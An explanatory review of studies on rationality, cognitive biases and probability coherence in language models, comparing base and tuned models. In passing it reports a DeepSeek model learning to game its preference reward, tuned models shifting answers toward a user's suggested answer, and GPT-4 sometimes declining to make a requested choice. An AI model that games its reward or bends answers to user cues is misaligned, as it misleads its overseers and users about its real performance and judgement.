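# Rationality and consistency in the judgements of large language models

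## What counts as a rational or consistent answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Companies offer these programs as assistants, and people ask them for judgements, such as how likely it is to rain, which of two gambles to take, or whether an argument holds. Logic, probability and the theory of rational choice supply rules for making such judgements, and psychologists have many experiments in which people break those rules in regular ways. Since about 2022, researchers have run the same experiments on language models. Much of that work concerns the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training may bring a model's judgements closer to any of three different standards, which are the rules, what people do, and what people want from a machine.

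### From base model to tuned model

Training begins with a very large body of text. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts it only to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a *base model*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, points out that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Given a question, it may simply produce more questions. Experimenters often get round this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, as Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues did in *Instructed to Bias* (2023).

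A *tuned model* is a base model after any further training that turns it into an assistant. Many papers call this an "aligned", "chat" or "post-trained" model. The usual first step is *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, its large model of 2020. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

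In the next stage, *human feedback training* (usually abbreviated RLHF), the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer, and then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward is therefore predicted approval. At the largest model size, contractors preferred the finished model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers. Because each ranking covers answers to only one prompt, the procedure also never checks whether answers to related prompts are consistent with each other.

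*Reasoning models* are trained further to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this training in detail. The model made 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, code or logic. A fixed rule gave points for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning in the required format, but not for the content of the reasoning. Training then made attempts that scored above their group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

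That first model was trained directly from a base model. DeepSeek-R1, the version for general use, also went through instruction tuning, and its final round of training added a preference reward for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The company found that training for more steps on this reward could teach the model to game it. Another DeepSeek model judged which answers were more helpful, so those preferences reflect human taste only indirectly.

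A question about which gamble to take has no answer key, so reasoning training on mathematics and code does not directly reward consistent choices. If the training does make choices more consistent, skills from those subjects must have carried over.

### Three yardsticks

Suppose a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's taxis, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identifies the taxi as Blue, and tests show that this witness names the colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was Blue?

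A *normative standard* is a rule for how one ought to judge. Suppose 15% of taxi accidents in a city involve Blue taxis and the rest involve Green ones. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in one accident was Blue. The normative standard for judging how likely the witness is to be right is Bayes' theorem. Out of 1,000 such accidents, 150 would involve a Blue taxi, and the witness would call 120 of those Blue. The other 850 would involve a Green taxi, and the witness would wrongly call 170 of those Blue. The witness would therefore say "Blue" 290 times and be right 120 times, so the probability that the taxi was Blue is about 41%.

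*Human-likeness* measures how closely a model's answers match people's answers, errors included. People commonly neglect the share of Blue taxis in the city, and someone who ignores it altogether will wrongly answer 80%. An answer of 41% therefore meets the normative standard but fails on human-likeness. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, put the question to GPT-3, and it answered 0.4. The same model made a common human error on another famous problem. Given a description of Linda, a bright and politically active woman, it rated "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". This is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

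People's expectations of a model are a separate matter. A judge who asks an assistant about the taxi presumably wants 41%, while a market researcher who uses the model as a stand-in for survey respondents wants 80%, if that is what respondents would say. Expectations can also differ from strict correctness. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, discuss the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People tend to reply "two", although the Ark was Noah's. An assistant could correct the slip or let it pass, as a polite listener might. Hagendorff and Fabi see a case for keeping the conversation fluent, but they weigh it against the harm that false information does. Ouyang and colleagues count a failure to notice false premises among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes, so OpenAI's researchers evidently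 wanted the correction.

Studies also differ in how they score human-likeness. Binz and Schulz counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. Under that rule, the answer of 0.4 to the taxi problem is human-like because it is correct, even though people usually get the problem wrong. A model can therefore score highly by doing little more than avoiding bizarre answers.

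*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) classified answers as correct or incorrect and as human-like or not. It tested seven models available in 2023 on 12 tasks, ten times each. GPT-3.5 gave the known human error in 21.7% of its runs and some other wrong answer in 44.1%. For GPT-4 the figures were 4.2% and 15.0%. Breaking the rules of probability is therefore not evidence that a model reasons as people do.

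The term *cognitive bias* needs a narrower meaning than "error". Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, define it as a systematic deviation from a norm of judgement. Itzhak and colleagues add that something that should be irrelevant changes the answer, which makes the bias measurable. For example, the argument "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be something else. Anyone who accepts it but rejects the same argument about made-up "zint" and "thade" is relying on how believable the conclusion is instead of on logic.

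Experimenters measure such a shift by writing two sets of questions, one with the irrelevant feature and one without it, and comparing how often the model picks the option that the bias favours. If it picks that option in 90% of cases with the feature and 70% without it, its *bias score* is the difference, 0.20. Scores run from -1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model shifts in the same direction as people do. A score of zero does not by itself show that a model reasons well, because a model that called every argument valid would also score zero.

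### Coherence and calibration

*Coherence* is a property of a set of answers. A model's probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they are true. The Linda answer is incoherent, and we can tell this without knowing Linda's job. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities fits a single probability distribution if and only if it does not allow a "Dutch book", a set of bets at those odds that would lose money whatever happens.

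*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers turn out right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen, so checking calibration requires knowing which events happened.

A model's probabilities can be coherent but badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day for 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them. The two probabilities add up to 100% each day, so they are coherent, but the forecast chance of rain is 40 percentage points higher than the share of days on which it rained.

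For the opposite case, suppose that over another 100 days a model answers two separate questions each day, one about rain and one about dry weather, as follows.

| Days | Stated chance of rain | Days with rain | Stated chance of a dry day | Dry days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days of type A | 60% | 30 | 50% | 20 |
| 50 days of type B | 40% | 20 | 50% | 30 |

When the model gave rain a 60% chance, it rained on 30 days out of 50, which is 60%. When the model gave rain a 40% chance, it rained on 20 days out of 50. The model gave dry weather a 50% chance on all 100 days, and 50 of them were dry. These 200 forecasts would pass a calibration check. Yet the probabilities of rain and dry weather add up to 110% on every day with a 60% rain forecast and to 90% on every day with a 40% rain forecast.

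Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, treats the two checks as complementary for this reason, and notes that coherence has the practical advantage that a tester can check it from the model's answers alone. He also warns against relying on it too much, because a model could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

A test of consistency has to specify which answers should agree. Andrews would count it as a violation if a model changes its answer when a problem is reworded, but he would hold the model's assigned role fixed within each test, since it is unclear that a model playing two different roles should give the same probabilities. Models can also fail the more basic test of answering an identical prompt consistently. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that the same model, given the same prompt ten times, would sometimes answer correctly and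 sometimes not. Some of this variation is by design, because assistants usually pick each word with some randomness, but it means a single answer may not represent the model's judgement.

### A worked case of expected utility

For choices under risk, the usual normative standard is expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, the value of a gamble is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent picks the gamble with the higher value. The agent can value money however it likes, but a single utility function must fit all its choices.

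Itzhak and colleagues use two pairs of gambles from the classic literature. In the first pair, one option is a 20% chance of $4,000 and the other a 25% chance of $3,000. In the second, one option is an 80% chance of $4,000 and the other $3,000 for certain. Many people take the $4,000 gamble in the first pair and the certain $3,000 in the second. Set u(0) = 0, which costs nothing, since moving the zero point of the scale changes no comparison. Then:

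- Choosing the 20% chance of $4,000 means that 0.20 × u(4000) > 0.25 × u(3000), so u(4000)/u(3000) is above 1.25.
- Choosing the certain $3,000 means that u(3000) > 0.80 × u(4000), so u(4000)/u(3000) is below 1.25.

No utility function produces both choices, though either is consistent without the other. If utility equals money, the utility of $4,000 divided by the utility of $3,000 is 1.33, and the agent should take the $4,000 gamble both times. If utility is the square root of money, a common way to model caution, the ratio is 1.15, and the agent should take the $3,000 option both times.

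The first pair is the second pair preceded by a 75% chance of ending up with nothing, whichever option one picks. Because that chance is the same for both options, it should not affect the choice. The tendency to switch to the sure thing is called the *certainty effect*.

Some papers don't separate expected value from expected utility. Itzhak and colleagues, for example, write that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected value. By that standard, taking the certain $3,000 is a mistake by itself, because the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. Under expected utility, only the reversal is a mistake.

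GPT-3 did not reverse its choice in the 2022 preprint by Binz and Schulz. It picked the $4,000 gamble with probability 0.22 in the first pair and 0.28 in the second, so it favoured the $3,000 option both times. On a similar problem with prizes of $2,500 and $2,400, its probability of choosing the riskier option fell from 0.39 to 0.20 once the alternative became certain, but it favoured the $2,400 option both times. Binz and Schulz list the certainty effect among the human biases that GPT-3 showed. A model can score positive for the effect when its probabilities shift, even if its favoured choice stays the same.

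### The first experiments

Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3 as a participant in a psychology experiment, an approach that much later work followed. They gave it twelve vignettes, short written scenarios such as the taxi and Linda problems. It answered six correctly, and all twelve answers counted as human-like under their generous rule. They also gave it over 13,000 choices between gambles. The largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of six well-known human biases.

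Binz and Schulz put little trust in the vignette results, with good reason. The scenarios are famous, so they may have been in GPT-3's training text, and small changes to them led to wrong answers. In one task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the question is which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, which most people miss. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. In another task, when told that all the taxis were Green or Blue, it still gave a 20% chance that the one in the accident was black.

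*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) is the published successor to the preprint with the Moses question. To avoid the problem of famous items, the researchers wrote 150 new variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles invite a quick wrong answer. In one, something doubles every day and takes 60 days to fill a space, and the question is when the space was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. They gave the puzzles to 455 people and ten OpenAI models.

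| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave answers that fitted neither column. Larger models made the tempting error more often than people do, but the error largely disappeared with ChatGPT. Written reasoning explains some of this. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its share of correct answers rose from 5% to 28%. But ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, so most of its advantage did not depend on writing out its reasoning. Scores rose similarly on 50 trick questions like the one about Moses, which need no mathematics, from 18% correct for GPT-3-davinci-003 to 88% for ChatGPT-4.

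The comparison cannot show that human feedback training caused the improvement. According to Itzhak and colleagues, GPT-3-davinci-003 had already been through both instruction tuning and human feedback training, yet it gave the tempting answer far more often than people did. ChatGPT differed from it in other ways too, and OpenAI published too little about either model for outsiders to separate the causes. Isolating the effect of tuning requires comparing a base model with its own tuned version.

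The main models in these experiments, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT-4, date from 2020 to 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, a June 2026 study, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a card task like the one GPT-3 failed when the cards were reshuffled, the models were significantly more accurate than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. When they estimated how often words occur, they still showed signs of the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The size of this effect varied with the model and the language of the prompt.

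## Experiments comparing models before and after tuning

A matched pair is a base model and a tuned version of it. The two have the same size and architecture and learned from the same original text. If they answer the same questions differently, the cause must be either the tuning or the way the experimenter collected the answers.

Comparing a model before and after tuning measures the combined effect of all the tuning stages. Researchers can separate the effects of instruction tuning and human feedback training only if the developer releases a model from each stage. Outsiders cannot make the comparison at all for GPT-4, because OpenAI never released its base version. Most of the evidence comes from smaller models that anyone can download. Each pair of models also represents only one training run, and a second run of the same tuning might have produced different results.

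### Three biases in GPT-3, T5 and Mistral

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of reasoning and bias, cites two early findings that seem to conflict. The first is that the tempting errors older GPT models made were weaker or absent in ChatGPT. The second is that instruction tuning gave some models biases that their base versions lacked. Itzhak and colleagues reported this second finding in 2023, after comparing GPT-3, Google's T5 and Mistral 7B with tuned versions of each.

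About 7,800 prompts were generated by filling in prices, probabilities and objects in question templates. Treatment prompts contain an irrelevant feature that control prompts lack. The target is the option that the bias favours. The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model picks the target, minus the same share for control prompts.

For the certainty effect, the target is the smaller prize, which is a gamble in the control prompts and guaranteed in the treatment prompts. For belief bias, the control arguments are about made-up objects and the treatment arguments are about real ones, with separate scores for valid and invalid arguments.

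Their other test used the *decoy effect*. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. The shop then adds a decoy, a $400 phone with a rating of 50. Nobody should buy the decoy, because the $350 phone is cheaper and better, but adding it makes people more likely to choose the $350 phone. A decoy can favour either the more expensive or the cheaper of the original options, so the test has a score for each.

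| Model | Tuning | Certainty | Belief (valid) | Belief (invalid) | Decoy (dearer target) | Decoy (cheaper target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | instructions and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | none | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
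| Flan-T5 | instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The certainty and belief scores rose in every family, though not every increase was statistically significant. T5's certainty score, for example, rose from 0.09 to 0.17, which could be chance. DaVinci-003 picked the smaller prize 67 percentage points more often when that prize was certain, a reversal that violates expected utility theory.

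The DaVinci results in the table are only tentative evidence that human feedback adds to the effect of instruction tuning, because OpenAI did not publish how it made these models and they may differ in other ways. The T5 and Mistral pairs are easier to interpret because instruction tuning is the only known difference within each pair. None of the T5 or Mistral models was trained on human feedback.

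The decoy results are mixed. Flan-T5 scored 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper option and −0.18 when the decoy favoured the more expensive one. Without a decoy, the model already chose the more expensive option almost every time, so a decoy could hardly raise that share.

GPT-4 has no public base version to compare with, but Itzhak and colleagues still tested it. They included one example question in the prompt because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose. It scored 0.20 on the certainty effect, compared with 0.43 for DaVinci-003 under the same conditions. DaVinci-003 had scored 0.67 without the example, which was an arbitrary choice such as one between a white and a black shirt. The size of these scores therefore depends a good deal on the prompt.

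### Unbiased, or unable to do the task?

A base model could score zero because irrelevant changes don't affect its choices, or because its choices don't depend on the content of the options at all. The second explanation seems to fit GPT-3 DaVinci. In the decoy test it picked the last option almost every time, whatever that option was. Itzhak and colleagues put the options in every possible order, so the target came last in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option prompts. A model that always picks the last option would therefore score 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17. In the certainty test, which always has two options, such a model would score exactly 0.00, as DaVinci did.

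The researchers also collected answers from tuned and base models differently. Tuned models wrote out their choice. For base models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, correcting for how probable each answer was after the word "Answer:" alone. They acknowledge that this difference might affect the results, though applying the correction to tuned models in small trials made little difference.

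A few solved examples in the prompt can help a base model that has not grasped the task. The examples used here were about other matters, so they showed the format without hinting at an answer. With them, Mistral's base model went from 0.03 to 0.31 on the certainty effect, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. At least in Mistral, something very like the human bias existed before tuning, but the prompt without examples did not reveal it. The other base models stayed near zero even with examples. Either they had no such bias or a few examples were not enough to get them to do the task.

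On the belief task, the GPT-3 models that judged more arguments correctly were also more biased. This would make sense if a model has to understand an argument's content before that content can bias its judgement. GPT-4 was an exception. It judged 84% of arguments correctly and had lower belief scores than either tuned DaVinci model. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training on mathematical reasoning may have helped, but they cannot separate the effect of that training from the effects of the model's other differences.

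So the 2023 results are good evidence that these tuned models had biases. They are weaker evidence that the base models were more rational.

### Survey questions in Llama 2

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, collected answers from base and tuned models in the same way. Each model produced a single letter after the same prompt, 50 times per question. The researchers took questions from Pew Research surveys of American opinion and altered them in five ways known to change people's answers. For example, people tend to agree with a statement put to them, and they are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The researchers mainly compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with their chat versions, which had both instruction tuning and human feedback training.

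In these tests, tuning seemed to reduce bias. The base and chat models were each tested for five biases at three model sizes, for a total of 15 tests each. The base models shifted significantly in the human direction in nine tests and in the opposite direction in five, with no significant shift in one. The chat models shifted in the human direction in five tests and in the opposite direction in two, with no significant shift in eight. Tuning made the models less responsive to changes of wording in general, so shifts in both directions became less common.

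The largest change was on questions worded with "allow" or "forbid". The base models scored −60, −55 and −42 percentage points, far from the human pattern, while none of the chat models' scores differed significantly from zero. A bias toward the letter A could explain the base models' scores. "A" meant "yes" in both versions of the question, so a model with this bias would endorse both allowing something and forbidding it. If so, the base models had a problem similar to GPT-3's with the last option, and tuning removed their bias toward a letter.

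Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the difference to human feedback training. There is reason to doubt this, because in their own data instruction tuning alone was enough to remove the effect on the allow/forbid test. Solar, a version of the largest Llama 2 with only instruction tuning, scored 6.8 on that test, which was also not significantly different from zero.

When a survey removes the middle option from a scale, people tend to move to the mild options on either side. The tuned chat models did this much more than the base models at every size, with scores of 20 to 26 points compared with −3 to 12. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because answers that would have gone to the middle have to go somewhere else.

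The chat models were also more sensitive to spelling mistakes and scrambled letters, which barely affect people. Both models showed a significant effect in 29 comparisons, and the chat model's effect was larger in 23 of them. A model whose answers change with typos but not with loaded wording has not become more consistent in general.

The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. They tested different biases in different models and read the answers in different ways, and the base models in both strongly favoured certain answer letters or positions. A bias score can change after tuning because the model has picked up a human tendency, or only because it has started to answer the question instead of choosing by letter or position.

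### Larger sets of biases

Both studies covered only a few biases. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a benchmark covering 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each, set in management scenarios. In the test for *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number, the model answers as a marketing manager deciding what share of a budget to spend on a promotion. In the treatment version, the model must first answer whether it intends to spend more than 87%. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If the model answers 40% without the anchor and 60% with it, the score is 20/60, or 0.33.

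Across 20 models available in 2024, the average score was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for *framing*, where describing the same facts differently changes the choice. Most of the 30 biases went in the same direction as in people. The clearest exceptions were status-quo bias and the disposition effect (selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones), where the models favoured change more than people do.

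Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picked answers at random. Its average score was about zero on every bias, as it should be. When they averaged the sizes of the shifts and ignored their direction, the random program scored 0.54, and the models all scored between 0.32 and 0.41. A high average size may therefore reflect erratic answers rather than bias. Low averages can also mislead. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), looked surprisingly unbiased but failed to choose any option in a third of its tests.

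Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models to test for eight biases, using scenarios that psychologists had helped to write. Depending on the model, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers matched the bias being tested. Larger models generally showed less bias, with most of the improvement coming below 32 billion parameters. Longer and more explicit prompts usually reduced bias too, but they made models more likely to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain.

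There is no control condition to subtract from these percentages, so they are not bias scores. A model guessing among three options would pick the biased one a third of the time, so the figures for the weakest models may partly reflect guessing. Some of the "biased" answers are defensible. One example offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Preferring the certain coins counts as a bias, although a cautious agent could prefer them without being inconsistent.

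Neither project compared models before and after tuning. Knipper and colleagues include something close to a matched pair, two models of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. The reasoning model QwQ-32B avoided the framing bias in 82% of answers, compared with 60% for the ordinary tuned model Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B also did better on the other seven biases in their table, leading by 17 and 19 percentage points on two of them, although the researchers say that reasoning models showed no comparable gain on biases other than framing.

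### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing a model before and after tuning can show that tuning changed its answers, but not whether the new pattern came from the tuning data or was already latent in the base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) addressed this problem by swapping the tuning data between two models, a method they call cross-tuning.

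Instruction tuning had changed the first two models in different ways. In T5, it raised the certainty effect and both belief scores, as the 2023 study had found. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the belief score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53, but the certainty effect fell from 0.00 to −0.13 and the belief score for valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32. These two decreases show that instruction tuning does not always push biases in the human direction.

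T5's tuned version had learned from Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks in question-and-answer form. OLMo's had learned from Tulu-2, a smaller set of conversations between users and assistants. The researchers trained each base model on each dataset:

| | Flan data | Tulu-2 data |
|---|---|---|
| **T5 base** | original combination | swapped |
| **OLMo base** | swapped | original combination |

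The researchers ran every combination three times with different random seeds, producing 12 tuned models. The seeds set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new weights. Models should resemble those that share their dataset if tuning data creates the biases, or those that share their base model if the base sets the pattern.

The researchers tested each model for 32 biases, the 30 from Malberg and colleagues plus the certainty effect and belief bias. Each model's 32 scores form a *bias vector*, which can be treated as a point in 32-dimensional space. They compared how tightly these points clustered when grouped by base model and by dataset. One measure was the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups.

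The base model therefore matters more than the dataset, but 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlap a great deal. On average, two models with the same base were about 11% closer together than two with different bases. For models with the same dataset, the figure was about 4%.

Belief bias on valid arguments gave the clearest individual result. All six models built on OLMo had negative scores, from −0.06 to −0.31, and all six built on T5 had positive ones, from 0.06 to 0.11, regardless of which dataset they were trained on. Scores for the certainty effect did not separate the two groups as clearly. OLMo trained on its original data scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 with the three seeds.

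That variation matters for the earlier matched-pair studies, which relied on one tuned model per pair. The certainty effect in T5 trained on Flan ranged from −0.01 to 0.25 depending only on the seed. The rise from 0.00 to 0.24 in GPT-3 after instruction tuning is about as large as that range, so a single pair is weak evidence that tuning caused it. The rise to 0.67 is much too large for seed variation to explain. Some other biases varied even more between seeds. On in-group bias, the favouring of one's own group, the three T5 models scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

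To save money, the researchers adjusted only a small added set of weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their models roughly resemble the fully tuned originals. Averaged over seeds, the two sets of bias scores correlated at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. But their T5 models scored only about 0.10 on belief bias for valid arguments, while the original Flan-T5 scored 0.50. The experiments may therefore understate the effect of the tuning data. As a check, the researchers tested six fully tuned models that other teams had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, and these also grouped by base model more than by dataset.

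In this experiment, "pretraining" includes the models' architecture and size as well as their original training text. T5 and OLMo differ in all three, and any of these differences could be responsible for the pattern. The experiment swapped only instruction data, so it doesn't test the effect of training on human feedback.

### How both findings can hold

The findings that tuning raises bias and that pretraining sets its pattern come from different comparisons. The 2023 study compared tuned models with untuned ones, whereas the cross-tuning experiment compared tuned models with each other. Results for belief bias on valid arguments are consistent with both findings. Before tuning, this bias was near zero in both base models, at −0.03 for T5 and 0.04 for OLMo. Tuning raised it in T5 and lowered it in OLMo, even when the models' tuning datasets were swapped. Tuning was therefore necessary for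 the bias to show, and the base model determined its direction.

Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a "latent" bias that tuning reveals. Their experiment does not establish that the bias exists in the base model. OLMo and T5 might respond to training differently for another reason, for example because one of them is better at logic to begin with. Later studies examined the internals of models, and whether a bias is already present before tuning seems to depend on which bias it is.

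The latent reading fits the evidence on social stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) located the internal states that contribute to stereotyped answers in small OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. The locations were very similar before and after tuning, and the strength of the stereotypes changed only modestly, as one would expect if models absorb stereotypes from ordinary text.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that, when given misleading cues such as a user's suggestion of a particular answer, four of the five base models changed their answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as their tuned versions did. Tuned models followed all seven kinds of cue, but only the suggested answer resembles an instruction, so better instruction-following is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The suggested answer was also the only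 cue that left a clear trace in the base models' internal activity. For the other six, tuning seems to have created the tendency to follow the cue, although it might also have changed how models use context in general.

### When success and failure add up to more than 100%

All of these tests involve choices or opinions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, turned to stated probabilities and tested newer models, including several that were current in the first half of 2026. They wrote 60 short scenarios with uncertain outcomes, such as a student preparing for an exam. A model estimates the chance that the student passes and, in a separate prompt, the chance that the student does not. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers define

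Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Fourteen of their 16 models had positive averages, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones, at −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the relevant probability outright, every model repeated it and Skew was zero.

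The labels do not follow from the formula. Removing the brackets gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100,

which stays the same if the two probabilities trade places. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. The Skew is −8, which counts as pessimistic. A model that gave a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of failing would also score −8. Skew measures whether a model claims too much or too little for the two outcomes together, so *over-claiming* and *under-claiming* are better names for its two directions.

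Cho and Koshiyama also report the separate averages for six models, which allows a direct check of the optimistic reading. The last column shows the difference between the two averages.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
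| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models gave failure a higher average probability than success. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 leaned towards failure more than the "pessimistic" Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities and is not optimistic in the ordinary sense, but they keep the label in their main results. Whether any of these models is too hopeful would depend on how often such students pass, which is unknown because the scenarios are invented. The benchmark does show incoherence in all 16 models.

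The same study contains 11 matched pairs, the largest set among the studies here, made up of models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Base Skew | Tuned Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
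| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Tuning lowered the total in all five of Alibaba's Qwen models and raised it in all four of Meta's Llama models. Coherence improves when Skew moves towards zero, and tuning moved Skew closer to zero in five models and further away in six. The tuned Llama models all over-claim, while some of the tuned Qwen models over-claim, some under-claim and one is almost exactly right on average.

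A base model's average near zero may again be a poor measure of its judgement, because wild answers in both directions cancel out. Three of the 11 base models also often failed to give a usable answer. The two larger Llama models gave one only about 60% of the time and Mistral's model 11% of the time, so Mistral's row is close to worthless.

The paper hypothesises that the split comes from the companies' reward schemes, with Qwen's favouring truthfulness and Llama's favouring helpfulness. Models within a family share much of their data and methods, so agreement among five Qwen models is weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated models. The families also differ in both their base models and their tuning. Only a swap like the one between OLMo and T5, with Llama's tuning applied to a Qwen base and Qwen's to a Llama base, could separate their effects.

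A warning in the prompt had a limited effect. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they describe as about a third of its Skew of +10. That comparison is unreliable because Skew adds two estimates together. If the average covers both questions, a fall of this size would take about 7 points off the Skew. The warning was also poorly suited to reducing Skew, because a model that followed it perfectly would lower its estimates for success and raise those for failure, which could leave the total unchanged.

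*SoundnessBench* (2026) offers a better test of optimism because it compares models' ratings of research proposals with experts' judgements of whether those proposals were sound or weak. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recognised 92.5% of the sound proposals but only 19.0% of the weak ones, and the tuned version recognised 92.8% and 19.2%. Both versions were too generous, so tuning did not cause the problem. A harsher prompt made both versions reject most proposals. The base model then accepted only 3.4% of the sound ones, compared with 17.2% for the tuned model, so tuning gave a little protection against overcorrection.

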